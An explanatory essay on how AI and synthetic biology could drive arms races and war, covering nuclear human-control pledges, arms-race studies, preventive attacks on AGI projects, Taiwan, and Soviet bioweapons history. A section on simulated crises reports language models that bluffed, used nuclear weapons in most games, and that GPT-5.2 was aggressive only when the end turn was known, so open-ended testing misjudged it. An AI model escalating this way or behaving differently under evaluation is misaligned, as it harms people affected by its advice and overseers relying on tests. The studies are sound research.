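| **Britain** | 2022 AI strategy and joint paper with the United States and France | Political control at all times, plus informing and carrying out decisions |
| **France** | 2022 joint paper, cited again in 2026 | Informing and carrying out decisions |
| **Russia** | 2026 report to a nuclear treaty conference | A "decisive role" for human judgement |
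| **China** | 2024 statement with the United States and 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and human control of weapons generally |
| **India** | February 2026 statement | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| **Pakistan** | Statement to the United Nations | Support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The fact sheet does not list Israel or North Korea. North Korea's absence matters more than most, given what it said in 2022.

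The Western commitments are the broadest on paper, because they cover the information that leaders receive as well as the order to fire. The American-Chinese statement covers only the decision to fire. Russia has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

Even the broader wording is ambiguous. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, cited in the Modern War Institute essay, says it is often unclear whether these promises apply to the assessment of early-warning data. A president could approve a strike that AI recommended in response to an attack that AI detected, and the government could still claim that a human was in control. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

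Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. (Bessent said "SI", for superintelligence, which the administration uses for AI in general.) China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The understanding Bessent described covers all major military action, so it is broader than the 2024 statement, but it does not specifically mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

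## How a crisis could escalate

A promise to keep humans in control matters most in a crisis, when leaders are short of time and unsure what the other side will do. Whether competition over AI makes crises more likely to end in war depends partly on whether arms races in general do. Political scientists have been trying to answer the broader question with data since the 1970s.

### Whether arms races lead to war

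In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. For each dispute, he multiplied the two countries' yearly growth rates in military spending and counted a product above 90 as an arms race. Two countries would reach that figure if each raised its spending by about 9.5 per cent a year. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

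Critics found several problems with this result. Wallace had counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars accounted for many of his 26 wars. One country's build-up could also count as a race in his index, because growth of 45 per cent on one side and 2 per cent on the other also gives a score of 90. In 1983 Paul Diehl merged overlapping disputes and required both countries to have raised their spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a race ended in war, and 10 of his 13 wars began without a race.

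Susan Sample compared the two approaches in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and concluded that the link between arms races and war was real, though weaker than Wallace had thought. Some countries that settled a dispute peacefully during a build-up went to war with each other within a few years. In later work, she found that the link largely disappeared among great powers after 1945, probably because of nuclear weapons.

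All these studies started from disputes, so they left out any arms race that frightened a rival into avoiding a dispute altogether. Some invented figures show how misleading that could be:

| | Pairs of countries | Disputes | Wars | Wars per dispute | Wars per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| **Not racing** | 100 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 8% |

The racing countries fought fewer wars, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would wrongly conclude that racing more than doubles the danger of war.

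Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison dealt with this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by starting with pairs of states that saw each other as threatening competitors, whether or not they had a dispute. They looked for arms races among these pairs between 1816 and 1993 and found that races still made both disputes and wars more likely. In 2011, however, Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races raise the risk of war only between established rivals, and mainly in the later stages of a long rivalry.

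It is still hard to tell how far arms races cause wars, since states that expect to fight buy weapons. The United States and China are long-standing rivals, which puts them in the dangerous group, but they also have nuclear weapons, and Sample found little connection among states that do. The data also cover military budgets and troop numbers, so they would barely reflect a contest between AI companies. The statistics are a reason to worry about the rivalry itself, but they cannot show how much AI adds to the danger. The case about AI therefore has to rest on how a war might start.

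### The commitment problem

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why wars happen even though two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, since war destroys lives and wealth. For example, if each state has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 and loses 20 from the fighting whether or not it wins, each expects to gain 30 from war, while an even split would give each 50.

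One of Fearon's explanations for why rational leaders might fight is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. Its rival may then prefer a preventive attack to facing a stronger opponent later.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a state values war now at 30, today's peace at 50, and life after its rival's AI breakthrough at 10. If *q* is the probability of the breakthrough, waiting is worth

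50(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 50 − 40*q*

This is less than 30 once *q* is above 50 per cent, so attacking is then the better choice. The rival would also suffer in a war, so it has good reason to offer better terms. If it guaranteed the weaker state at least 30 after a breakthrough, waiting would never be worse than fighting. But after the breakthrough, the rival could take back the extra 20, and the weaker state could not stop it. The two governments could therefore go to war even if both wanted peace and understood each other perfectly.

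The result depends on how well an attack would work. War is worth 30 only if it is certain to stop the rival's project. If there is an even chance that the rival rebuilds and the attacker ends up with nothing, war is worth only 15, and it is worthwhile only when the breakthrough is more than 87.5 per cent likely.

Rendall and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, for instance by monitoring an agreement better than human inspectors could. That would do little to help a state that fears its rival will get AGI first, unless the rival shared the system before gaining a decisive lead.

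### Attacking a nuclear-armed rival

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. They considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They kept that finding in a revised version for RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports that, according to the RAND version, the risk depends on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

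Nuclear weapons can make attacking much less worthwhile. In the illustration, suppose an attack has a probability *r* of causing nuclear war, which the attacker values at −1,000, and is otherwise worth 30. Its average value is 30 − 1,030*r*, which is below 10 when *r* is above about 2 per cent. Above that probability, the state should not attack even if it is certain that its rival will make the breakthrough.

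This argument assumes that life after the breakthrough would be bad but bearable. A leader who expected the rival to use its AI to destroy his country might value that outcome at −1,000 too. If he were also certain of the breakthrough, attacking would be the better choice unless it was certain to cause nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash therefore argue that the danger is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and give the first state to adopt it a lasting advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and much less reason to attack.

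They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is surprising, because the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. One possible explanation is that a state with AGI would know the technology worked, while a state without it would be guessing. It might also have new weapons that made an attack easier.

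The historical evidence for this finding is limited. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme, raised the idea with Soviet officials, and decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be much more dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons.

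Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI* included preventive strikes on Chinese data centres among the extreme steps the United States should consider if China were about to reach AGI first.

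Beliefs also shaped the advice participants gave in a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to news of an AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give officials who disagree a chance to object.

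Clark points out that teaching leaders how powerful AI might become could make them readier to attack a rival. He notes that most people would still think it crazy not to tell them. They are probably right, because a leader who learned about it suddenly, in the middle of a crisis, would have less time to think. But advocates who describe superintelligence as a decisive prize should recognise that they may be giving leaders a reason to go to war.

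States can also make an attack less attractive. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways: protecting AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival so that it has less to fear from waiting. Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage when the attacker can deny responsibility. Burdette and Demelash favour protecting projects with dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres. These would make a preventive attack harder, but they would also weaken deterrence under MAIM, which relies on states being able to sabotage each other's projects.

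### When both sides expect to win

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose two states are again competing for a prize worth 100 and a war would cost each 15. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from fighting. No settlement can give both 55, so they fight. If each puts its chance at 60 per cent, each expects 45, and an even split satisfies both, even though they are still too optimistic.

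AI makes such optimism more likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The two sides could in principle compare what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength, and some advantages disappear when revealed. For example, a state that proved it could break into its rival's command network would show the rival what to repair. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders in a crisis might face large amounts of AI-generated data, some of it false and some planted by a third party.

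Governments also know little about each other's red lines. Generous and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a state would respond to an attack on its AI infrastructure, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be legitimate targets in a war. An attacker might consider a strike on a data centre a limited attack on property, but if the data centre also ran the victim's military logistics, the victim might see the strike as the start of a general attack.

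### Whether faster development would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in her essay for Perry World House's collection that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when everyone knows that something important is coming but nobody can tell how close a rival is. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Korea, Berlin and Cuba.

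Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent crises once it exists. She describes it as "cognitive infrastructure", a system leaders could use to predict the effects of a blockade or how a rival was likely to interpret a military exercise. Governments and companies would build their own simulations but agree on common assumptions and formats. If rivals' systems gave roughly similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

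Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can at least see published test results and roughly how much computing power others are using, and she suggests tracking energy use and auditing hardware. She accepts that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secret could lose out, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed is itself a danger because competition makes companies and states cut corners, and racing also gives them more to hide.

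Racing could shorten the period before AGI arrives, but this would lower the total risk of war only if the yearly risk did not rise too much. As a rough example, a 1 per cent yearly risk over 20 years gives a total risk of about 18 per cent. If racing shortened the period to 5 years but raised the yearly risk to 5 per cent, the total would be about 23 per cent. Under these assumptions, racing is safer only if the yearly risk stays below about 4 per cent. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, racing would remove less uncertainty.

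Better information removes only one of Fearon's causes of war. A state that learns it has overestimated itself may back down, but one that learns, correctly, that its rival will soon be able to dominate it has a stronger reason to attack now. In the earlier illustration, a forecast that raised *q* from 40 to 80 per cent would turn a peaceful state into an attacker. Kreps's case for openness is good where states are close to equal or power is shifting slowly, but she has not shown that better information would help a state that was about to lose.

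### Less time to decide

AI can also escalate a crisis by acting, or prompting people to act, before leaders have decided what they want. Armed forces have a strong reason to let machines respond quickly, since a drone that waits for permission may lose to one that does not. Even if that choice is sensible for each side, it can leave both with less control over the crisis.

In a small example from financial markets, automated trading helped drive the American stock market down several per cent in minutes on 6 May 2010. Prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast. Rival armed forces have no shared mechanism like this, although their governments can set up channels for talking in a crisis.

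Yuna Wong and her colleagues at RAND explored the military version in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They concluded that the speed of autonomous systems could lead to unintended escalation, and that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, partly because a state that puts its own people in danger shows that it cares about the outcome. Generous and colleagues worry that governments may use force more readily when they expect few of their own people to die. But losing a machine could be easier to forgive than losing a crew, so uncrewed forces might also give leaders more room to back down. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

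Generous and colleagues also warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks and propaganda below the level of open fighting could turn a minor crisis into a major war, skipping the intermediate steps at which leaders would normally pause. The danger is worse if a state fears for its nuclear forces. LawAI, a research institute, points out that in the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, as far as the public knows. If AI-guided drones made it easier to assassinate a president, the government might give launch authority to more people. That would protect its ability to retaliate but increase the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

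A crisis between great powers may also begin with a war that initially involves none of them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that research has neglected this danger. Its simplest model multiplies the number of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that great powers join 5 per cent of smaller wars on opposite sides, 10 per cent of those wars escalate, and diplomats stop 90 per cent of the escalations. One smaller war in 2,000 would then become a great-power war. If faster weapons doubled the rate of escalation and diplomats stopped only 80 per cent of the escalations, the figure would be one in 500.

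None of the Cold War's proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to good communication and to having hours to decide. It also helped that patrons could deny responsibility for their allies' actions or delay support. AI could weaken all of these safeguards by speeding up events and improving surveillance, which would make denial harder. There are also many conflicts that could escalate. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most since records began in 1946, and India and Pakistan now have great-power patrons on opposite sides. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also improve crisis management, and they do not estimate the overall risk of a great-power war.

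### Taiwan

These dangers are most likely to occur together in Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend it, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

Taiwan's chip industry could either encourage or deter a Chinese attack. A war would probably stop the factories, which depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, so China could not expect to capture a working industry. A war would also severely damage China's own economy. Many people in Taiwan have hoped that the world's need for its chips would help protect it.

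A race to AGI weakens that protection because China would lose less than the United States if the supply of Taiwanese chips stopped. American export controls have already cut Chinese companies off from most of the best chips. Suppose the United States starts with five times as much computing power as China, and doubles it every year with Taiwanese chips but adds only 20 per cent a year without them. China's computing power grows by 50 per cent a year from its own factories in both cases. After three years, the American advantage would be about 12 to 1 with Taiwanese supply and 2.6 to 1 without it.

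A Chinese leader who feared a decisive American lead could therefore see a blockade of Taiwan as a form of preventive attack, one that would slow American AI without attacking American soil. The United States would have an equally strong reason to break the blockade. China would not necessarily start a war over chips, since it has other reasons to want Taiwan and much better reasons to avoid a war. China's incentive to blockade Taiwan also weakens as the United States and its allies build more chip factories elsewhere, though China might feel pressure to act before they finished.

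AI could make a Taiwan crisis harder to control in other ways. Generous and colleagues ask whether and how the United States would strike first if China were about to use a new AI-designed weapon against Taiwan. American leaders would have to decide without knowing exactly what the weapon could do.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to study how AI systems behave in a crisis by having language models play the leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one model controlled all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up arms against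 each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a more demanding experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in crises over issues such as territory and the survival of a government. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move, which could be a bluff, and then chose its actual move. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

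In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield. About three-quarters of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, which would be aimed at the enemy's homeland, but all-out nuclear war was rare. When one model used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down no more than about a quarter of the time, and threats provoked more escalation than they prevented. No model chose to concede or surrender, though some reduced the level of violence.

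GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and never won. When it knew the game would end on a particular turn, it became much more aggressive and won 75 per cent of the time. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have misjudged how it would behave under pressure.

The New York Post's headline called the models "bloodthirsty", and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes them as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. That figure is the share of games, not decisions, in which somebody used a nuclear weapon. The games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. If the chance of nuclear use were 17 per cent on each turn, about 95 per cent of 16-turn games would include at least one use. A 17 per cent chance per turn would still be very high.

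There are good reasons not to treat the simulation as a forecast. The sample was small, at 21 games between three models, and games involving the same model are not independent of each other. Two of the models were not their developers' most capable at the time. The simulation also included accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and these occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Accidents are realistic, but they mean that the models' choices do not explain everything that happened.

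The deadline effect may partly come from the rules of the game too. When players know which turn is the last, nobody can retaliate after it, so aggression near the end is less risky. After a real deadline, such as the arrival of an enemy fleet, leaders and their countries still have to live with the consequences. A model also loses nothing if its simulated cities are destroyed, and it may have learned from fiction and strategy books that a nuclear crisis is supposed to escalate.

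Max Lamparth and colleagues gave more than 200 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed in important details, including how aggressive they were. The study used older models than Payne's did. Repeating Payne's games with human players, and with small changes to the instructions, would show how much of the nuclear use came from the models and how much from the design of the game.

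No government has said that it would let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so Payne's results are most relevant to models that advise people. AI Frontiers argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. A more plausible risk is that an officer with ten minutes to decide asks a model how an enemy will respond to a threat, and gets a confident answer that may be wrong. Payne's games suggest that officials should test such a system under the deadline it would face in use, because it may behave differently without one.

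## Whether synthetic biology is driving a weapons competition

Synthetic biology is the engineering of living things by designing or rewriting their genetic material. Like AI, it has large commercial uses and some possible military ones, and governments worry that a rival will exploit it first. It is harder to tell whether they are building biological weapons in response to each other, because states almost always hide such weapons. The Cold War is the best test case, because the United States gave up its programme and researchers later learned a good deal about the Soviet one.

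### How the Soviet Union responded to American restraint

Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced the American weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years but continued its defensive research. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had finally succeeded.

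Nixon had several motives. The political scientist Yelena Biberman writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that he thought the weapons had little value in battle and were unreliable as a deterrent. He also hoped that giving them up would soften criticism of American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. According to a U.S. State Department history, the announcement was also meant to help win Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. None of these motives depended on Soviet restraint, and Nixon did not ask for any in return.

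The Soviet programme grew, although Richardson's equations would predict that it should have shrunk if it had mainly been a response to the American one.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and the Soviet Union had dropped its opposition earlier in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote the final text. Leitenberg (2014), in his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that they removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

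### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

The Soviet documents on the decision to expand the biological weapons programme are still secret, so Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructed it largely from interviews with former Biopreparat employees and their publications. He identifies six factors. The Soviet Union already had a programme, dating from 1928, whose staff could argue for a bigger one. It had a civilian biotechnology industry that could provide cover. Leading scientists lobbied for the expansion. The armed forces had plenty of money and wanted any new military technology that appeared in the West. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead militarily and worried about a war with China. Finally, the government had a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

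The most influential lobbyist was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Zilinskas thinks he feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind and saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for it. Ovchinnikov and his colleagues told the leadership that the Soviet Union had to answer similar American work. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but several scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons. His lobbying resembles what AI companies are accused of doing when they exaggerate a Chinese race to superintelligence because they benefit from the fear of it.

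American deception may have made the scientists' story easier to believe. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by mid-year.

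According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that this deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States was cheating, and that this belief gave the programme some of its momentum. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a stronger passage, which suggests that the deception may have led to a huge increase in the production of one weapon. In 2014, however, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty, citing interviews with former officials and scientists. He added that Central Committee documents never mention the deception, but the ones he had date from 1986 or later, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

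These accounts are easier to reconcile if the belief in American cheating affected the size of the Soviet programme more than its existence. Soviet leaders could have expanded the programme for other reasons, then made more of a particular weapon because they thought the Americans were making it too. The belief cannot explain everything, because the programme began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one, and it continued even though Soviet intelligence apparently never found a secret American programme in two decades of looking. The Soviet Union was competing with the United States in general, but the United States had stopped developing biological weapons.

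### What the treaty could not do

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had no inspectors, so a government that broke it ran little risk of being caught and punished. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it on as many as fifteen occasions. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

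Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and in September of that year Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military biological sites. Negotiations over that access collapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

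The lack of verification also hurt the United States, which had ended its offensive programme, as it claimed, but had no agreed way to prove this to Moscow. Inspections might have corrected the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating and made secrecy harder to rely on. They would have done much less about scientists who wanted funding or generals who wanted every new technology.

Because the Soviet Union kept the size of its programme secret, the United States had no reason to restart its own. If an inspector had discovered the expansion in 1975, American officials might have demanded that Moscow end it, but some would probably have wanted to match it. Verification therefore works best when governments have already agreed how to respond to a violation, which also applies to proposals to verify AI agreements.

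### Why defence can look like preparation for attack

The BWC allows countries to work with dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes. This exception is necessary because a country cannot develop a vaccine without studying the disease. But it creates an unusually difficult security dilemma. A laboratory that studies how to stop an attack has to consider what an attacker might do, and it may need much the same staff and equipment as one preparing to carry out an attack.

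Secrecy makes this worse, because a rival that sees a government's closed laboratory and growing budget may well assume the government is developing weapons. But governments have good reasons to hide some of their defensive research, since publishing it could show an enemy which threats their population is unprepared for. Openness can also help a rival build weapons. Leitenberg thinks the Soviet Union copied technical details of old American weapons that the Pentagon had carelessly published.

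Suppose two countries each want to spend $100 million a year on biodefence for their own reasons, and neither wants an offensive weapon. Each also adds 80 cents for every dollar of the other's spending that it cannot explain. If all the work is secret, each ends up spending $500 million a year. If each publishes enough to explain three-quarters of its spending, the figure falls to $125 million.

Countries are often wrongly suspected of pursuing biological weapons. Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cite a study of the 44 countries suspected since 1915. Eighteen probably never had a programme and another three only considered one, so nearly half the suspicions were wrong or premature. In the same collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane warn that such suspicions can drive arms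 racing. The opportunities for suspicion are also growing. Biberman cites a project that counted at least 69 maximum-containment laboratories open, under construction or planned in 27 countries, and found that only one of those countries had effective oversight of research that could be misused.

There is little evidence that this dilemma has produced weapons programmes. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) notes that Russia has spent years accusing the United States of running secret weapons laboratories, yet no country is known to have started a programme in response. This is a weak test, because governments that recognise an accusation as propaganda have no reason to respond to it. The Second World War is a better example of the dilemma. The Allies set up programmes so that they could retaliate if Germany used biological weapons, and they overestimated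 how advanced the German work was. But Cross and Carus think that American officials used poor intelligence to justify a programme that influential scientists already wanted.

### What governments allege now

The US government said in its April 2025 arms-control compliance report that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Its claims about Iran and China were weaker. It said that Iran still intends to research and develop such weapons, and that China's activities raise concerns about its compliance with the BWC. All four governments deny violating the treaty, and Russia also denies the Soviet violation that Yeltsin admitted.

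Russia and China have made accusations of their own. In 2022 Russia claimed that the Pentagon was funding military biological laboratories in Ukraine and planned to spread disease through migrating animals. The US State Department called this "absurd", since nobody could have kept the animals out of Russia or its neighbours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese officials suggested that the virus might have leaked from a US Army laboratory. Biberman worries that repeated false alarms will make governments slower to respond to a real threat.

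The American allegations deserve more weight than the story about migrating animals, particularly because Russia has kept its military laboratories closed to outsiders. But the evidence for the allegations is mostly secret, and Western intelligence has a poor record on biological weapons. It exaggerated Germany's programme, missed the extent of Japan's and badly underestimated the Soviet one. Even if the allegations are correct, an arms race would require a response such as the United States reviving its own weapons programme, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

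### Whether new technology makes the weapons more attractive

Biberman thinks genetic engineering and AI are removing the difficulties that made biological weapons impractical. She expects engineered weapons to favour the attacker because they could take countless forms and would be hard to detect or trace, and she warns of a "genetic arms race". She cites two signs of growing interest: Putin's 2012 prediction of weapons based on genetics, and a 2020 Chinese military textbook that called biotechnology "a brand-new territory for the expansion of national security". These statements show military interest, but they do not show that anyone is building a weapon.

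Cross and Carus think synthetic biology is highly unlikely to drive an arms race. They count only about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with a peak of ten in the late 1970s and far fewer now. Most programmes employed under 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. Cross and Carus attribute this restraint more to the weapons' limited military value than to the strong international norm against them, because states find it easy to ban weapons they do not want. They also criticise the assumption that states will build a weapon simply because technology allows it.

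The Soviet case partly supports both sides. The program expanded after genetic engineering arrived and gave Ovchinnikov something new to promote, so technology did influence what a government wanted. But American and British scientists had access to the same discoveries, and their governments did not resume building weapons. New technology seems to have mattered most where powerful people were already looking for a military use for it.

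The strongest evidence that Cross and Carus offer about the present is that the number of programmes has not risen as biology has advanced. Secrecy weakens that evidence. If outsiders can detect only one programme in three, for example, an increase from six to nine would look like an increase from two to three, which could easily be a mistake in the intelligence. Their argument from military value also depends on the weapons staying much as they were, and at least three things could change:

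- **Control of effects.** Nixon objected that the consequences were uncontrollable, and COVID-19 has made that objection more vivid. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic is useless even as a deterrent, because its owner could not control it. A government that thought it could confine the harm to an enemy might reason differently, even if it was wrong.
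- **Cost.** Cheaper tools would matter most to poorer states. The United States, China and Russia could already afford a programme, so a lower price would do little to change their decisions. A military programme also needs experienced staff and an organisation to support them, which better software cannot fully replace.
- **The number of capable actors.** More capable states would mean more possible rivalries. Ten states form 45 pairs that might suspect each other, while 20 form 190. Each state would also find it harder to work out who was responsible for an attack.

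Better technology could also increase the use of biological weapons without starting an arms race, because a victim that does not realise it has been attacked will not respond. Cross and Carus expect states to be most interested in assassination, sabotage and covert attacks on an enemy's economy, mainly because the attacker can deny responsibility.

### What AI adds

The best direct measurement of AI's contribution concerns its effect on the number of capable actors. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent much of the laboratory work involved in making a virus. 76 of them could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77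 could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The participants with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In the clearest case, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

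The trial does not rule out an effect from AI, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left it with little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, about 12 per cent of the AI group would have finished, and the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. When the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

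These results are also out of date, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and frontier models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, partly because people may get better at using AI and combine it with specialised tools. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so even a participant who finished would have been far from able to carry out a real project.

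In June 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding about well-resourced actors is more relevant to rivalry between states than the trial, because a government would hire experts, not novices. But it is a company's assessment of its own product, and a model's ability to help experts build a weapon does not give their government a reason to want one.

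### Competition in biotechnology and competition in weapons

Countries are competing openly in biotechnology, and the competition is growing. Biberman notes that a US national commission has urged the country to "out-innovate" its strategic competitors, and that NATO adopted a biotechnology strategy in 2024 for defensive purposes. China treats the field as important to national security. Governments are therefore reacting to each other, as they are in AI. But much of the work is for medicine, farming and industry, and would go ahead without a foreign rival. By the tests used for AI, this is a technology race with some military interest.

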